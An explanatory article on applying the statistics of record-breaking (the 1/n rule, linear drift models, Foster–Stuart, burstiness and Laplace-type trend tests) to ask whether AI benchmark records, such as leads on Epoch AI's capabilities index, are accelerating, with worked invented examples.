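# Are AI Benchmark Records Accelerating? Tests Borrowed from the Statistics of Record-Breaking

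## What is a record series, and what could "accelerating" mean?

A record is a result better than every earlier result in the same series, and a record series lists those records in chronological order. Examples include the successive best times over 100 metres and the heights of the buildings that have been the world's tallest. Krug's *Records in a changing world* describes the theory of records as a mature branch of probability, with uses in meteorology, hydrology, athletics and evolutionary biology. Artificial intelligence now produces record series too. Developers score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and new models keep beating the best scores. It is harder to tell whether the record-breaking is speeding up.

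Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between then and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Much of this apparent speed-up comes from GPT-4's long lead at the start of the data, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year...* describes the recent jumps between leaders as faster but smaller. Whether faster but smaller jumps count as acceleration depends on what the word means.

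The answer matters because people treat a speed-up as one sign that AI is hastening AI research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of an acceleration. OpenAI and Anthropic both include a speed-up in their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its critical threshold for self-improvement partly as AI bringing about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), is progress at twice the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much to the work, with AI as a plausible cause. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, examined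 Anthropic's research between August and October 2026 and estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. However, a steady record series would not prove that AI contributes little. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation of research may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

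### Records, releases and waiting times

A leaderboard is a public list of models' scores on a benchmark. The best score so far is the state of the art (SOTA), or current record. A release is a model that a developer makes public on a given date, and here it counts as one attempt at the record. Most attempts fail, and of the 168 models the ECI covers, only eighteen, including GPT-4, have led it since March 2023.

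Each record has a date and a record value, which is the score, time or size it sets. The waiting time is the time between one record and the next, so eight records give seven waiting times. The eighth record still stands, and nobody can yet know how long it will last.

Anyone who compiles such a series has to decide how to treat ties, tiny improvements and same-day releases. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) counts a model only if it scores higher than all previous releases, so a tie is not a record. In its study of leads on the ECI, Epoch AI accepts any increase, however small, and acknowledges that some leads ended on differences too small to distinguish from measurement error. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and both scored higher than GPT-5.4 Pro, its model from March. A compiler could count one record or two for that day, and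 the choice would change the waiting times between records.

### Three meanings of acceleration

A record series improves by definition, so a new best score shows only improvement, not acceleration. Acceleration means that records now fall faster than they used to. If a benchmark's record rose by ten points every ten months for six years, it would have improved greatly without accelerating.

"Faster" is itself ambiguous, and people often run clustering together with it. Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *On the Records*, compared record series from sport, games, technology and experimental evolution, and measured three properties separately:

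- Arrival acceleration: records come more often as time passes, so the waiting times shrink.
- Value acceleration: the record value rises faster as time passes.
- Burstiness: records cluster into short busy spells, with long quiet ones between them.

An invented benchmark shows that each can occur without the others. In every row, the first model scores 10 per cent and the eighth record, set 70 months later, is 80 per cent. Only the six records in between differ.

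| Version of the series | Months in which records fall | Record values (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 |
| Arrival acceleration only | 0, 16, 30, 42, 52, 60, 66, 70 | 10, 26, 40, 52, 62, 70, 76, 80 |
| Value acceleration only | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 10, 14, 20, 28, 38, 50, 64, 80 |
| Burstiness only | 0, 2, 32, 34, 36, 38, 68, 70 | 10, 12, 42, 44, 46, 48, 78, 80 |

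Under arrival acceleration, the waiting times shrink from 16 months to 4. The gains also shrink from 16 points to 4, so the score still rises by one point a month from record to record. Labs could produce this pattern by improving their models at a constant pace and releasing them in smaller and smaller steps. More frequent releases can on their own look like faster progress, so Epoch AI guards against this effect in its trend studies. In one version of the analysis, it draws a straight line from each record to the next and measures the daily rise.

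Under value acceleration, records arrive at regular intervals, here every ten months, but the gains get larger. The score rises by 18 points in the first 30 months and by 42 in the last 30. A study of the dates alone would not detect this acceleration.

The bursty version has two records at the start, four in the middle and two at the end, with 30 empty months on either side of the middle group. Each half of the period contains four records, so there is no overall acceleration, and the score again climbs one point a month from record to record. An observer in month 38 would have just seen four records in six months, after 30 months with none, and could easily have mistaken them for the start of a lasting acceleration. The next record came 30 months later. Of the three patterns, burstiness is the easiest to mistake for acceleration, especially when the latest records form a burst.

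The frequency of new records and the speed at which the record value changes can even move in opposite directions. Berdahl and colleagues note that in some speed-skating events, new records seem to come at least as often as before, while the record itself changes more and more slowly.

### What a change of scale does

Whether a result is a record depends only on how it compares with earlier results. As *A record-driven growth process* (2008) puts it, the definition involves only inequalities. Replacing every score with its square root, its logarithm, or any other function that gives larger numbers for larger scores changes the gaps between scores but not their order, so every record falls on the same date as before. Arrival acceleration and burstiness depend only on those dates, so they stay the same too. This lets Berdahl and colleagues compare sprint records with supercomputer records without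 first agreeing on a common unit.

Value acceleration, by contrast, depends on the scale. In the version of the invented series with value acceleration, the gains grow from 4 points to 16, but as a percentage of the previous record they fall from 40 to 25. The same eight scores therefore slow down on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances. Measuring the share of remaining failures that each record removes makes the acceleration much stronger than it looks in points. The step from 10 to 14 per cent removes about 4 per cent of the failures, while the step from 64 to 80 removes 44 per cent. Each of these scales is valid for a different question.

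The choice comes up with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Between 2019 and 2025 it doubled roughly every seven months on research-like tasks, according to figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. A quantity that doubles on a fixed schedule gains more minutes in each period than in the one before, so it shows value acceleration when measured in minutes. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, with no acceleration. Epoch AI uses the logarithm, so it looks for doublings that come faster over time. The same problem arises in sport. Berdahl and colleagues convert running times into speeds so that all their series rise, but a steady fall in seconds is not quite a steady rise in metres per second.

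The ECI doesn't even have a natural unit. Epoch AI calls a value on the index, by itself, "an abstract number". So "twice as fast", which is central to Anthropic's threshold, has a definite meaning only after someone has fixed the scale. The dates of the records don't depend on that choice.

Some changes to the scores can still affect records. Rounding can turn 61.2 and 61.4 into the same number and so erase a record. Re-estimating the scores can also erase one, because it does more than change their scale. Epoch AI refits its index as it adds benchmarks and models, which shifts past scores a little each time. It reports that this rarely changes the rankings much, but a refit could still remove a narrow lead and the record date that came with it.

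### Null models, p-values and power

Real series are less regular than the table, and luck alone can produce a run of short waits. Statisticians therefore start with a null model, a simple process that they assume generated the data until they find evidence against it. They then calculate how often this process would produce a pattern as striking as the one observed.

One simple null model for waiting times is that all possible orders of the same seven waits are equally likely. Seven waits can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and only one has every wait shorter than the one before it, as in the arrival-acceleration version of the invented series. The probability of that order under the null model is about 0.0002. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the null model is true. Many researchers reject the null model when the p-value is below 0.05,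 and Berdahl and colleagues use the stricter limit of 0.01 in their tests.

A p-value is calculated by assuming the null model is true, so it cannot be the probability that the null model is true. A small p-value also doesn't show what is wrong with the null model. If the null model is that records arrive at random at a constant average rate, a series could depart from it because the records are speeding up, slowing down, or clustering. The result also depends on which null model is chosen. Records that arrive at regular intervals for years show no acceleration relative to a constant average rate, but they would be surprising if every release were a fresh draw from one unchanging distribution, because new records would then become steadily rarer.

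A large p-value means little unless the test had a fair chance of finding the effect. That chance is the test's power, and it is very low for short record series. Four records give three waits, which have six possible orders, so even if each wait is shorter than the last, the p-value is one in six, or about 0.17. The test therefore can't detect acceleration at the 0.05 limit. With five records, the lowest possible p-value is one in 24, or about 0.04, and reaching it still requires each wait to be shorter than the last. With eight records, the seven waits form 21 pairs, and up to four of those pairs can be in the wrong order before the p-value passes 0.05.

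Low power may have affected one finding about AI. Epoch AI checked whether four measures of capability changed pace with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and first appeared in September 2024. It found no change on an index it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code. The index had only about a year of results from older kinds of models, and Epoch AI cautions that a real acceleration could have gone undetected with so short a baseline. It also suggests another explanation, that recent training has not focused on work under such tight limits, in which case progress on this benchmark may have continued at its old pace.

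## How often do records fall when nothing is accelerating?

If attempts don't tend to improve over time, records become rarer. The first attempt is a record by default, and each later one has to beat the best of a growing number of predecessors. A short probability argument gives the exact rate at which records become rarer, and statisticians often use that rate to judge whether a real series has too many records to be explained by chance. It is a poor test for acceleration, however, because steady progress also produces more records than chance alone would.

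### Attempts that never improve

The simplest null model treats attempts as independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by earlier results. Glick derives the chance of a record under this model in *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*. If there have been ten attempts and no ties, each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The tenth is a record only if it is the best of the ten, which has probability 1/10. In the same way, the nth attempt is a record with probability 1/n. This result does not depend on the shape of the distribution, so it applies equally to rainfall and to test scores.

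The expected number of records in n attempts is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly. A hundred attempts produce 5.19 records on average, a thousand produce 7.49, and a million produce only 14.39. Glick found that people, including mathematicians and statisticians, usually guess too high.

Vancouver's rainfall fits the formula closely. Glick took 65 years of figures for each of the twelve months and counted the record highs and lows, reading each series forwards and then backwards. The 48 counts averaged 4.77 records, and the formula predicts 4.76.

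Under the i.i.d. model, one record also has no effect on the chance of another. Krug shows this by splitting the event into parts. For attempts 20 and 50 both to be records, three things must happen:

- Attempt 20 is the best of the first 20, which has a probability of 1/20.
- Attempt 50 is the best of attempts 21 to 50, which has a probability of 1/30.
- The best of all 50 attempts is among those last 30, which has a probability of 30/50.

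These three events are independent, so their probabilities multiply to 1/1,000. This equals 1/20 times 1/50, the result for two unrelated events. A run of quick records therefore doesn't make another record soon any more or less likely.

Independence also makes it easy to calculate how much the number of records varies by chance. The kth attempt contributes 1/k − 1/k² to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and the total variance is the sum of these contributions. For 100 attempts the variance is 3.55 and the standard deviation 1.88, so most series of that length contain between three and seven records. Ten or more occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so a researcher who found ten would reject the i.i.d. model at the usual significance level.

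Most of those records come early. The first 50 attempts produce 4.50 on average, and the next 50 only 0.69. Doubling the number of attempts adds about 0.69 records on average, however long the series already is, and has an even chance of adding none.

A record set at attempt 40 still stands at attempt 80 if the best of the 80 is among the first 40, which has a probability of one half. The typical wait for a new record is therefore about as long as the history before it. Measured in attempts, the median wait is 4 between the second and third records, then 10, 26, 69, 183, 490 and, between the eighth and ninth, 1,316. Each median is roughly e (about 2.72) times the one before, so waiting times grow exponentially with the number of records.

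Medians are the right summary here because rare but extremely long waits make the mean wait infinite. Yet the most likely wait is one attempt. Krug points out that the infinite mean creates an asymmetry between past and future records. The record before a late one falls, on average, about halfway between the start and that late record, but the expected wait for the next record is infinite.

The 1/n rule assumes that no two attempts tie, so it predicts too many records when scores are rounded. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) describes American weather stations that logged temperatures in whole degrees Fahrenheit. The rounding affected the number of records enough that it could, in principle, have hidden the effect of global warming.

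### More attempts each year

The i.i.d. model measures time in attempts rather than the months or years most people use. The difference matters when the number of attempts per year is growing. In 1975 Yang investigated whether such growth could explain why Olympic records fell much more often than the 1/n rule predicts. In Yang's model, each Games draws on a larger population of athletes than the last, but the athletes are no better on average.

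Suppose that 100 athletes enter the first Games, 200 the second, 400 the third and 800 the fourth. Each of the 1,500 is equally likely to be the best so far, so the chance that the fourth Games produce a record is 800/1,500, or 53 per cent. If the doubling continues, the chance approaches one half. In general, if the population grows by a factor a at each Games, the probability of a record approaches (a − 1)/a. Records then occur at a constant average rate, and because they remain independent of one another, the gaps between them vary like the gaps between sixes in repeated rolls of a die.

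Yang estimated that the population grew by a factor of about 1.08 every four years. The formula gives a long-run probability of 0.08/1.08, or about 0.074, of a record at each Games, which is roughly one every 54 years in each event. Real Olympic records fell far more often. To produce a record at every second Games, the population would have had to double every four years. Yang concluded, as quoted by Berdahl and colleagues, that the rapid record-breaking was "not due mainly to the increase in population".

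The same reasoning applies to AI models. If the number of releases grew by a fixed percentage every year, records would arrive at a constant rate even if the models were no better on average. If that percentage rose, records would arrive more and more often, and the series would show arrival acceleration without any improvement in the typical model.

### Steady improvement

A growing population could not account for the Olympic records, so Ballerini and Resnick assumed that the athletes themselves were improving. In their 1985 linear drift model, the nth score is a random draw from an unchanging distribution plus c times n, where c is a fixed gain per attempt.

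Under this model, too, the probability that a new attempt sets a record settles at a constant above zero. Early attempts eventually fall so far behind that even a lucky one could no longer be the record. A new attempt therefore has to beat only fairly recent ones, and the number of those that matter stops growing.

Under steady improvement, the probability of a record stays above zero in the long run only if the upper tail of the random part, meaning its unusually high values, has a finite average (Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues, 2020, *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*). If extremely high scores are so common that this average is infinite, steady improvement never catches up with them, and the probability of a record falls to zero.

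For most distributions nobody has an exact formula for the probability at each attempt. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, give one for the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many values:

probability of a record at attempt n = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

In the standard form of this distribution, a gain of c = 0.077 per attempt is about 6 per cent of the standard deviation. The formula then gives a long-run probability of 0.074, the same as Yang's model gives for population growth of 8 per cent. The two models agree at every step because the best of a large group of Gumbel draws also follows a Gumbel distribution, and making the group 8 per cent larger shifts that distribution up by ln 1.08, which is 0.077. More athletes and better athletes can therefore produce the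 same pattern of record dates, so we cannot tell from the dates alone which is at work.

| Step in the series | Chance of a record with no growth or improvement (per cent) | Chance with 8 per cent more entrants per step, or the equivalent steady improvement (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 51.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 9.4 |
| 50 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 7.4 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart in the first ten steps. Over the first 100 steps, the expected totals are 5.2 and 10.4 records, and over the next 100 they are 0.7 and 7.4. Slow improvement can therefore go unnoticed in a short series. The probability of a new record levels off only after roughly 1/c attempts, or about 13 in this example.

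Climate scientists have used the linear drift model successfully, treating each year's temperature on a given calendar date as one attempt. According to Wergen, a warming of 1 per cent of a standard deviation per year should make a heat record about 27 per cent more likely after 30 years than in a stable climate. At 202 European stations, where temperatures rose by about 1.5 per cent of a standard deviation per year between 1975 and 2005, researchers found around 40 per cent more heat records than a stable climate would produce.

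A trend's effect on the number of records depends on its size relative to the random variation. Annual global averages fluctuate much less than the temperature on a single day, so warming has a far stronger effect on their records. Wergen puts the increase in the rate of new global records at around 2,800 per cent in the decade before the review. Similarly, a benchmark with less noisy scores would produce more records from the same rate of progress.

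### The right null model for acceleration

If every attempt scores exactly one point more than the last, with no luck involved, the series improves at a constant pace, yet all of the first 100 attempts are records. Under the i.i.d. model, the probability of 100 records in a row is 1 divided by the number of ways to order 100 attempts, which is less than one in a googol.

Rejecting the i.i.d. model is therefore evidence of improvement or of a growing number of attempts, but not of acceleration. The ECI has had eighteen leaders, far more than the 5.7 that 168 models with i.i.d. scores would produce on average, but steady progress could easily explain the excess.

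A test for acceleration needs steady progress as its null model. In both Yang's model and the linear drift model, steady progress produces records at a constant average rate. Gouet and colleagues note that under linear drift, the probability of a record never rises from one attempt to the next. It starts at 1, falls, and levels off. If records become more frequent per attempt, and the increase is too large to be luck, steady linear improvement alone cannot explain it.

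In the example with 8 per cent growth, about 3.2 of the 10.4 records expected in 100 steps come in the first ten, so a steadily improving series looks at first as if it is slowing down. A test that assumes a constant rate from the first attempt is therefore somewhat less likely to find acceleration than it should be, especially in a short series. Starting the analysis later, once the record rate has settled, reduces the problem but leaves fewer records to test.

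### Better attempts or more varied ones?

Records can also become more frequent because attempts vary more, even if their average stays the same. A field in which people try increasingly unusual methods might produce more failures and more record-breaking successes. Krug studied this case using distributions whose width grows as a power of the number of attempts.

The effect depends on how likely extreme scores are. If the distribution has a heavy tail, so that extreme scores are fairly common, the number of records still grows in proportion to ln n, but faster. With an exponential tail, where extreme scores are rarer, it grows in proportion to the square of ln n. With a uniform distribution, where every score between two limits is equally likely, it grows in proportion to the square root of n. In all three cases the chance of a record at each attempt still falls towards zero, whereas steady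 improvement keeps it constant. That difference shows up only in a long series, and Berdahl and colleagues warn that the two explanations are hard to tell apart in real data.

One proposed test looks at the correlation between successive records. The proposal is that one record makes another more likely to follow under steady improvement, but less likely under growing variance. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables with a linear trend* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) found that the effect of steady improvement is more complicated than this. The paper divides the probability that two consecutive attempts are both records by what it would be if the two events were independent. A ratio above 1 means that a record makes another more likely on the next attempt, and a ratio below 1 means that it makes another less likely.

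Under steady improvement, the ratio depended on the distribution. It was below 1 for the uniform and normal (bell-curve) distributions, exactly 1 for the Gumbel, and slightly above 1 for the exponential. With heavy tails it was well above 1, and in one such case consecutive records were about three times as common as independence would imply. Wergen's review reports no satisfactory explanation for these correlations. For growing variance, Krug's simulations produced only negative correlations, or none in the long run when the tails were heavy.

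A clearly positive correlation would therefore favour steady improvement with heavy tails over growing variance. A negative correlation would not distinguish growing variance from steady improvement, because steady improvement also produces one when scores are normally distributed.

Even this limited test requires a list of the failures, because the ratio depends on whether the attempt right after a record was also a record. If a list contains only records, two entries three months apart could be consecutive attempts or have fifty failures between them. Wergen describes this problem in athletics, where the total number of attempts is hard to establish because leaderboards usually include only a few very good performances. A list of AI releases is more complete, since it includes models that failed to take the lead, but it omits models that labs trained and never released.

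### The Foster–Stuart test and its relatives

Foster and Stuart developed the classic record-based test in 1954. They had noticed that record highs and lows in Oxford's annual rainfall were much rarer than records in the yearly athletics championships of the British Amateur Athletic Association. Their test requires the full series of results. The researcher counts the record highs and lows in the series and compares those counts with what the i.i.d. model predicts.

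The difference between the number of record highs and record lows reveals a trend in the average, because record highs become more common and record lows almost disappear when results are improving. The sum of the two counts is better at revealing a change in the spread, because growing variance produces more records in both directions. When every result is available, comparing the sum with the difference distinguishes growing variance from steady improvement more directly than correlations do.

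For 100 i.i.d. attempts, excluding the first because it is both a high and a low, the number of record highs minus the number of record lows averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Seven highs and one low would put this difference about two standard deviations above average. The total number of record highs and lows averages 8.4, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so a total of eight would be ordinary. Together, these results would suggest a rising average without showing a change in spread. They would not show acceleration, because a steadily improving series also tends to produce more highs than lows.

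Record lows can be hard to interpret, because an AI developer may deliberately release a small, cheap model that scores badly, and a record low from such a model is weak evidence about progress. A related test avoids lows by counting record highs twice, once forwards from the start of the series and once backwards from the end. Glick explains that under the i.i.d. model, these two counts behave exactly like the counts of highs and lows. In an improving series, the forward count is high and the backward count is low, because the latest results are already near the top. Vancouver's monthly rainfall averaged 4.17 record highs forwards and 4.71 backwards, which gives no sign that rainfall was increasing. This version also needs the results that set no record. If the list contains only records, every entry is a record read forwards but only the last is a record read backwards, so even a purely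 random series would appear to improve.

Climate researchers use another related test, which compares the number of heat records with the number of cold records. In a stable climate the two should be about equal. Wergen cites a study of many American weather stations that found a significant effect of global warming on the ratio of heat to cold records. That result is grounds to reject the hypothesis of a stable climate, but a ratio above 1 does not by itself show that warming is accelerating.

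Gembris and colleagues tested the record values in athletics instead of counting the records. They estimated the mean and standard deviation of performances in each event, then compared the actual records with the best results expected from i.i.d. draws from a normal distribution. They could not reject constant ability in 50 to 80 per cent of the events. Their null model is narrower than Foster and Stuart's because it also assumes a normal distribution, so a rejection could mean either that athletes improved or that the normal distribution fits exceptional performances poorly.

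A later test by Franke, Wergen and Krug uses records to study the distribution the measurements come from. They shuffle the measurements, which removes any real trend, and then add an artificial steady improvement. If consecutive records are more common than they would be if records occurred independently, the original measurements probably have a tail heavier than the exponential. Averaging over many shuffles lets the test work with fewer than 64 measurements. The test can reject a light-tailed distribution, but it cannot detect progress or acceleration because shuffling removes the original order.

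## How are acceleration and burstiness measured?

The usual baseline for measuring acceleration and burstiness is a Poisson process, in which events occur randomly and independently at a constant average rate, because steady progress eventually produces records at a constant average rate. The measures below need only the dates and values of the records, not the failed attempts.

The example throughout is an invented series of eight records, set in months 0, 20, 26, 35, 36, 39, 41 and 42. The waits between them are 20, 6, 9, 1, 3, 2 and 1 months. The analysis takes place in month 48, when the eighth record has stood for six months. The waits generally get shorter, and the last five records fall within seven months, so the series could be accelerating, bursty or both.

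### Burstiness as relative spread

The simplest measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation, r, which is the standard deviation of the waiting times (σ) divided by their mean (μ):

r = σ / μ

In the example, the mean wait is 6 months and the standard deviation is 6.32 months, so r is 1.05. If all waits were equal, r would be 0. In a long Poisson process, r is 1 because the waits follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Clusters separated by long gaps push r above 1, because many waits are far below the mean and a few are far above it. Berdahl and colleagues use r as their measure of burstiness. It has no unit, so researchers can use it to compare series that run over decades with series that run over weeks.

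To place systems as different as email and earthquakes on one scale, Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, introduced a burstiness parameter that runs from −1 to 1. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give it in the form that most researchers now use:

B = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

B is −1 for a perfectly regular series and 0 for a long Poisson process, and it approaches 1 as clustering becomes extreme. In the example B is 0.03, very close to the value for a long Poisson process, but because there are only seven waits, this value can't be interpreted as it would be in a long series.

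### Why short series need a correction

A short series can't reach the top of the scale. For n waits, the spread is greatest when one wait takes up the whole period and the others are zero, which makes r equal to √(n − 1). With seven waits, r is at most 2.45, so B can't exceed 0.42.

The middle of the scale shifts too. Exponential waits owe much of their spread to rare, very long waits, and a short series usually misses those. Kim and Jo calculated that a Poisson process observed for n waits typically has an r of √((n − 1)/(n + 1)). With seven waits that is 0.87, which gives a B of −0.07. Their corrected measure, A, is −1 for a regular series, 0 for a typical Poisson series and 1 for the burstiest possible series, whatever the number of waits:

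A = (√(n + 1) × r − √(n − 1)) / ((√(n + 1) − 2) × r + √(n − 1))

In the example A is 0.16, so the series is somewhat burstier than a typical Poisson series of the same length. The same r means less in a longer series:

| Number of waits | B of a typical Poisson series | Largest possible B | A when r is 1.054, as in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 7 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
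| 17 | −0.03 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.82 | 0.03 |

The n in the correction should be the number of waits, and *Universal time scales linking topology and dynamics in temporal networks* (2026) uses it this way. Kim and Jo's model joins the end of the period to its beginning, so it has as many waits as events, but a record series has one fewer wait than records. Using the eight records as n would lower A in the example from 0.16 to 0.14. The formula also assumes that the standard deviation is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by n, while many statistics programs divide by n − 1.

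The correction removes the average error but not the random variation. For seven waits from a Poisson process, r² averages 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.45. The example's r² of 1.11 is less than one standard deviation above average, so an A of 0.16 is no evidence of clustering.

If the true distribution of waits has a heavy tail, B needs far more data. Stadlan, Birkett and Rife (2026), in *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives*, simulated several such distributions and found that B was still too low on average with more than a thousand waits. They propose instead comparing the distance from the median wait to the 99th percentile with the distance from the median to the 75th. Below about a hundred waits, though, their measure is less certain than B, so it doesn't help with a series of seven or even seventeen waits.

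### Memory between waits

The values of r, B and A do not depend on the order of the waits, so they are the same for all 5,040 orderings of the example's waits. But order affects how bursty a series looks. Goh and Barabási rearranged the waits of a simulated Poisson process, and the series looked bursty when they grouped short waits together and regular when they placed short waits next to long ones.

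Their memory coefficient, M, captures this effect. It is the ordinary correlation between each wait and the next:

M = average of (wᵢ − μ₁)(wᵢ₊₁ − μ₂), divided by σ₁σ₂

Here wᵢ is the ith wait, μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of all the waits except the last, and μ₂ and σ₂ are those of all the waits except the first. M is positive when long waits tend to follow long ones and short waits short ones, and negative when long and short waits tend to alternate. The example has six pairs of neighbouring waits, starting with 20 and 6, and its M is 0.38, which is higher than the M of Japanese earthquakes (about 0.2) and many human activities (below 0.1). But with six pairs, even normally distributed waits would need a correlation of about 0.81 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

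An M near zero doesn't show that the waits are independent either. In *Limits of memory coefficient in measuring correlated bursts*, Jo and Hiraoka (2018) investigated why mobile phone calls have almost no memory by this measure although they come in long trains of calls in quick succession. They derived M from the distribution of train lengths and found that it could be close to zero even when long trains were much more common than they would be if the waits were independent. M compares only neighbouring waits, and a train is a pattern across many of them.

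### Acceleration as an area

Berdahl and colleagues measure arrival acceleration from a graph of the cumulative number of records against time. If both axes run from 0 to 1, a series with equal waits follows the diagonal. When records speed up, the curve starts out below the diagonal and catches up at the end. The measure is the signed area between the two:

arrival acceleration = 1/2 − area under the curve of record counts

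A positive area means that records came more often as time passed, and a negative area means that they came less often. With straight lines between the points, the example has an area of 0.24. The series in the first section whose waits shrink evenly from 16 months to 4 has an area of 0.11. The bursty series in that section has an area of exactly 0, because its curve lies as far above the diagonal in some months as below it in others. This cancellation is a drawback, because a slowdown followed by an equal speed-up would also give an area of 0.

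Value acceleration uses the same construction, with the record value in place of the number of records. If each record in the example adds ten points, so that the scores run from 10 to 80, the two curves coincide and value acceleration is also 0.24. If the gains instead shrink in proportion to the waits, value acceleration is 0.

With ten-point steps, value acceleration falls from 0.24 to 0.09 when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the score.

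Neither area accounts for chance. An arrival acceleration of 0.24 would be much stronger evidence if it came from seventy waits than if it came from seven.

### The Laplace and Lewis–Robinson tests

The Laplace test turns the area into a statistical test. If records arrive as a Poisson process, then for a given number of records their dates are spread over the observation period like points thrown at random. The average date should therefore be near the middle of the period. If the rate is rising, too many of the dates are late. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, give the statistic for a series that ends on a fixed date:

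L = (sum of the record dates − Nτ/2) / (τ√(N/12))

N is the number of records after the one that starts the observation period, and τ is the length of that period. In the example, N is 7 and τ is 48 months. The dates add up to 239, compared with an expected 168, and the denominator is 36.7, so L is 1.94. When the rate is constant, L approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the chance of a value at least this high is about 0.026.

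If the series ends at its last record instead, the Laplace statistic is the signed area multiplied by √12 × n/√(n − 1), where n is again the number of waits. In the example, this is 0.24 times 9.9, or 2.39. The multiplier grows roughly with the square root of n, so the same area in a series with four times as many waits would give a statistic nearly twice as large.

Clustering without any trend can also produce a large L. Lewis and Robinson noticed in 1974 that the test often found trends in data where none could exist, especially when the waits were more variable than exponential ones. Their remedy was to divide by the coefficient of variation:

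LR = L / r

The null model is now a renewal process, in which each wait is drawn independently from the same distribution, which can have any shape. If the waits vary a lot, a few long ones can easily fall at the start by chance, and dividing by a large r allows for that. In the example, LR is 1.84, with a p-value of 0.033.

When waits are more regular than in a Poisson process, dividing the Laplace statistic by r strengthens the evidence. Kvaløy and Lindqvist analysed cycles of movement in the small intestines of 19 people, where r was 0.53. Dividing by r raised the statistic from 1.95 to 3.67 and lowered the two-sided p-value from 0.051 to 0.00024.

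Both tests look for a change in one direction. In another of Kvaløy and Lindqvist's examples, a mining machine broke down often at first, then less often, then often again. The Lewis–Robinson test gave a p-value of 0.50, while a version designed to detect such reversals found a significant trend.

The normal approximation is also doubtful with so few records. For very small samples, Kvaløy and Lindqvist suggest shuffling the completed waits and leaving the unfinished one at the end. In the example, 42 of the 5,040 possible orders produce dates that add up to 239 or more, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Only this version of the test gives a p-value below the 0.01 limit that Berdahl and colleagues use, so an analyst should choose the test before looking at the results.

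### How a rising rate imitates burstiness

Dividing by r corrects a trend test for clustering, but a trend also distorts the measures of clustering. For example, records in a long series might arrive at random, first ten months apart on average and later two months apart. Within each phase the process is Poisson, and r is 1. If an analyst pools equal numbers of waits from both phases, the mean is 6 months and the standard deviation is 8.25 months, so r is 1.37 and B is 0.16. M rises to 0.24 because consecutive waits usually come from the same phase.

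A changing rate can make B positive even when no event affects any other (Barucca, 2025, *Maximum Entropy Temporal Networks*). A gradual rise has the same effect. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, a review by Karsai and Jo (2024), includes a model in which the rate grows as a power of time, and this is enough to give the waits a heavy tail. A high r in an accelerating record series therefore doesn't establish that records trigger one another or share a common cause.

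False memory has also appeared in real data. *A multiple filter test for the detection of rate changes* (2013) describes nerve cell recordings in which successive waits were significantly correlated over the whole series. Most of the correlation disappeared when the researchers divided the series into sections with a roughly constant rate.

Eight records are too few to divide into sections, so the alternative is to rescale time. The analyst first estimates Λ(t), the expected number of records up to time t, and then replaces each date t with Λ(t). This stretches periods when records are frequent and compresses periods when they are rare. If the original series was a Poisson process with a changing rate, the rescaled one has a constant rate, as *Temporal fluctuation scaling in nonstationary counting processes* (2013) explains. Kvaløy and Lindqvist use the same idea in reverse to simulate series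 with both a trend and clustering.

If the rate in the example rises in proportion to the time since the first record, the expected number of records grows with the square of that time. The new dates are therefore the squares of the old ones: 0, 400, 676, 1,225, 1,296, 1,521, 1,681 and 1,764. The waits between them are 400, 276, 549, 71, 225, 160 and 83. The choice of unit doesn't affect r, A or M.

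| Measure | Before removing the trend | After removing the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation, r | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Corrected burstiness, A | 0.16 | −0.22 |
| Memory coefficient, M | 0.38 | −0.11 |

All the apparent clustering and memory is gone. The remaining waits are slightly more regular than those of a typical Poisson series, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

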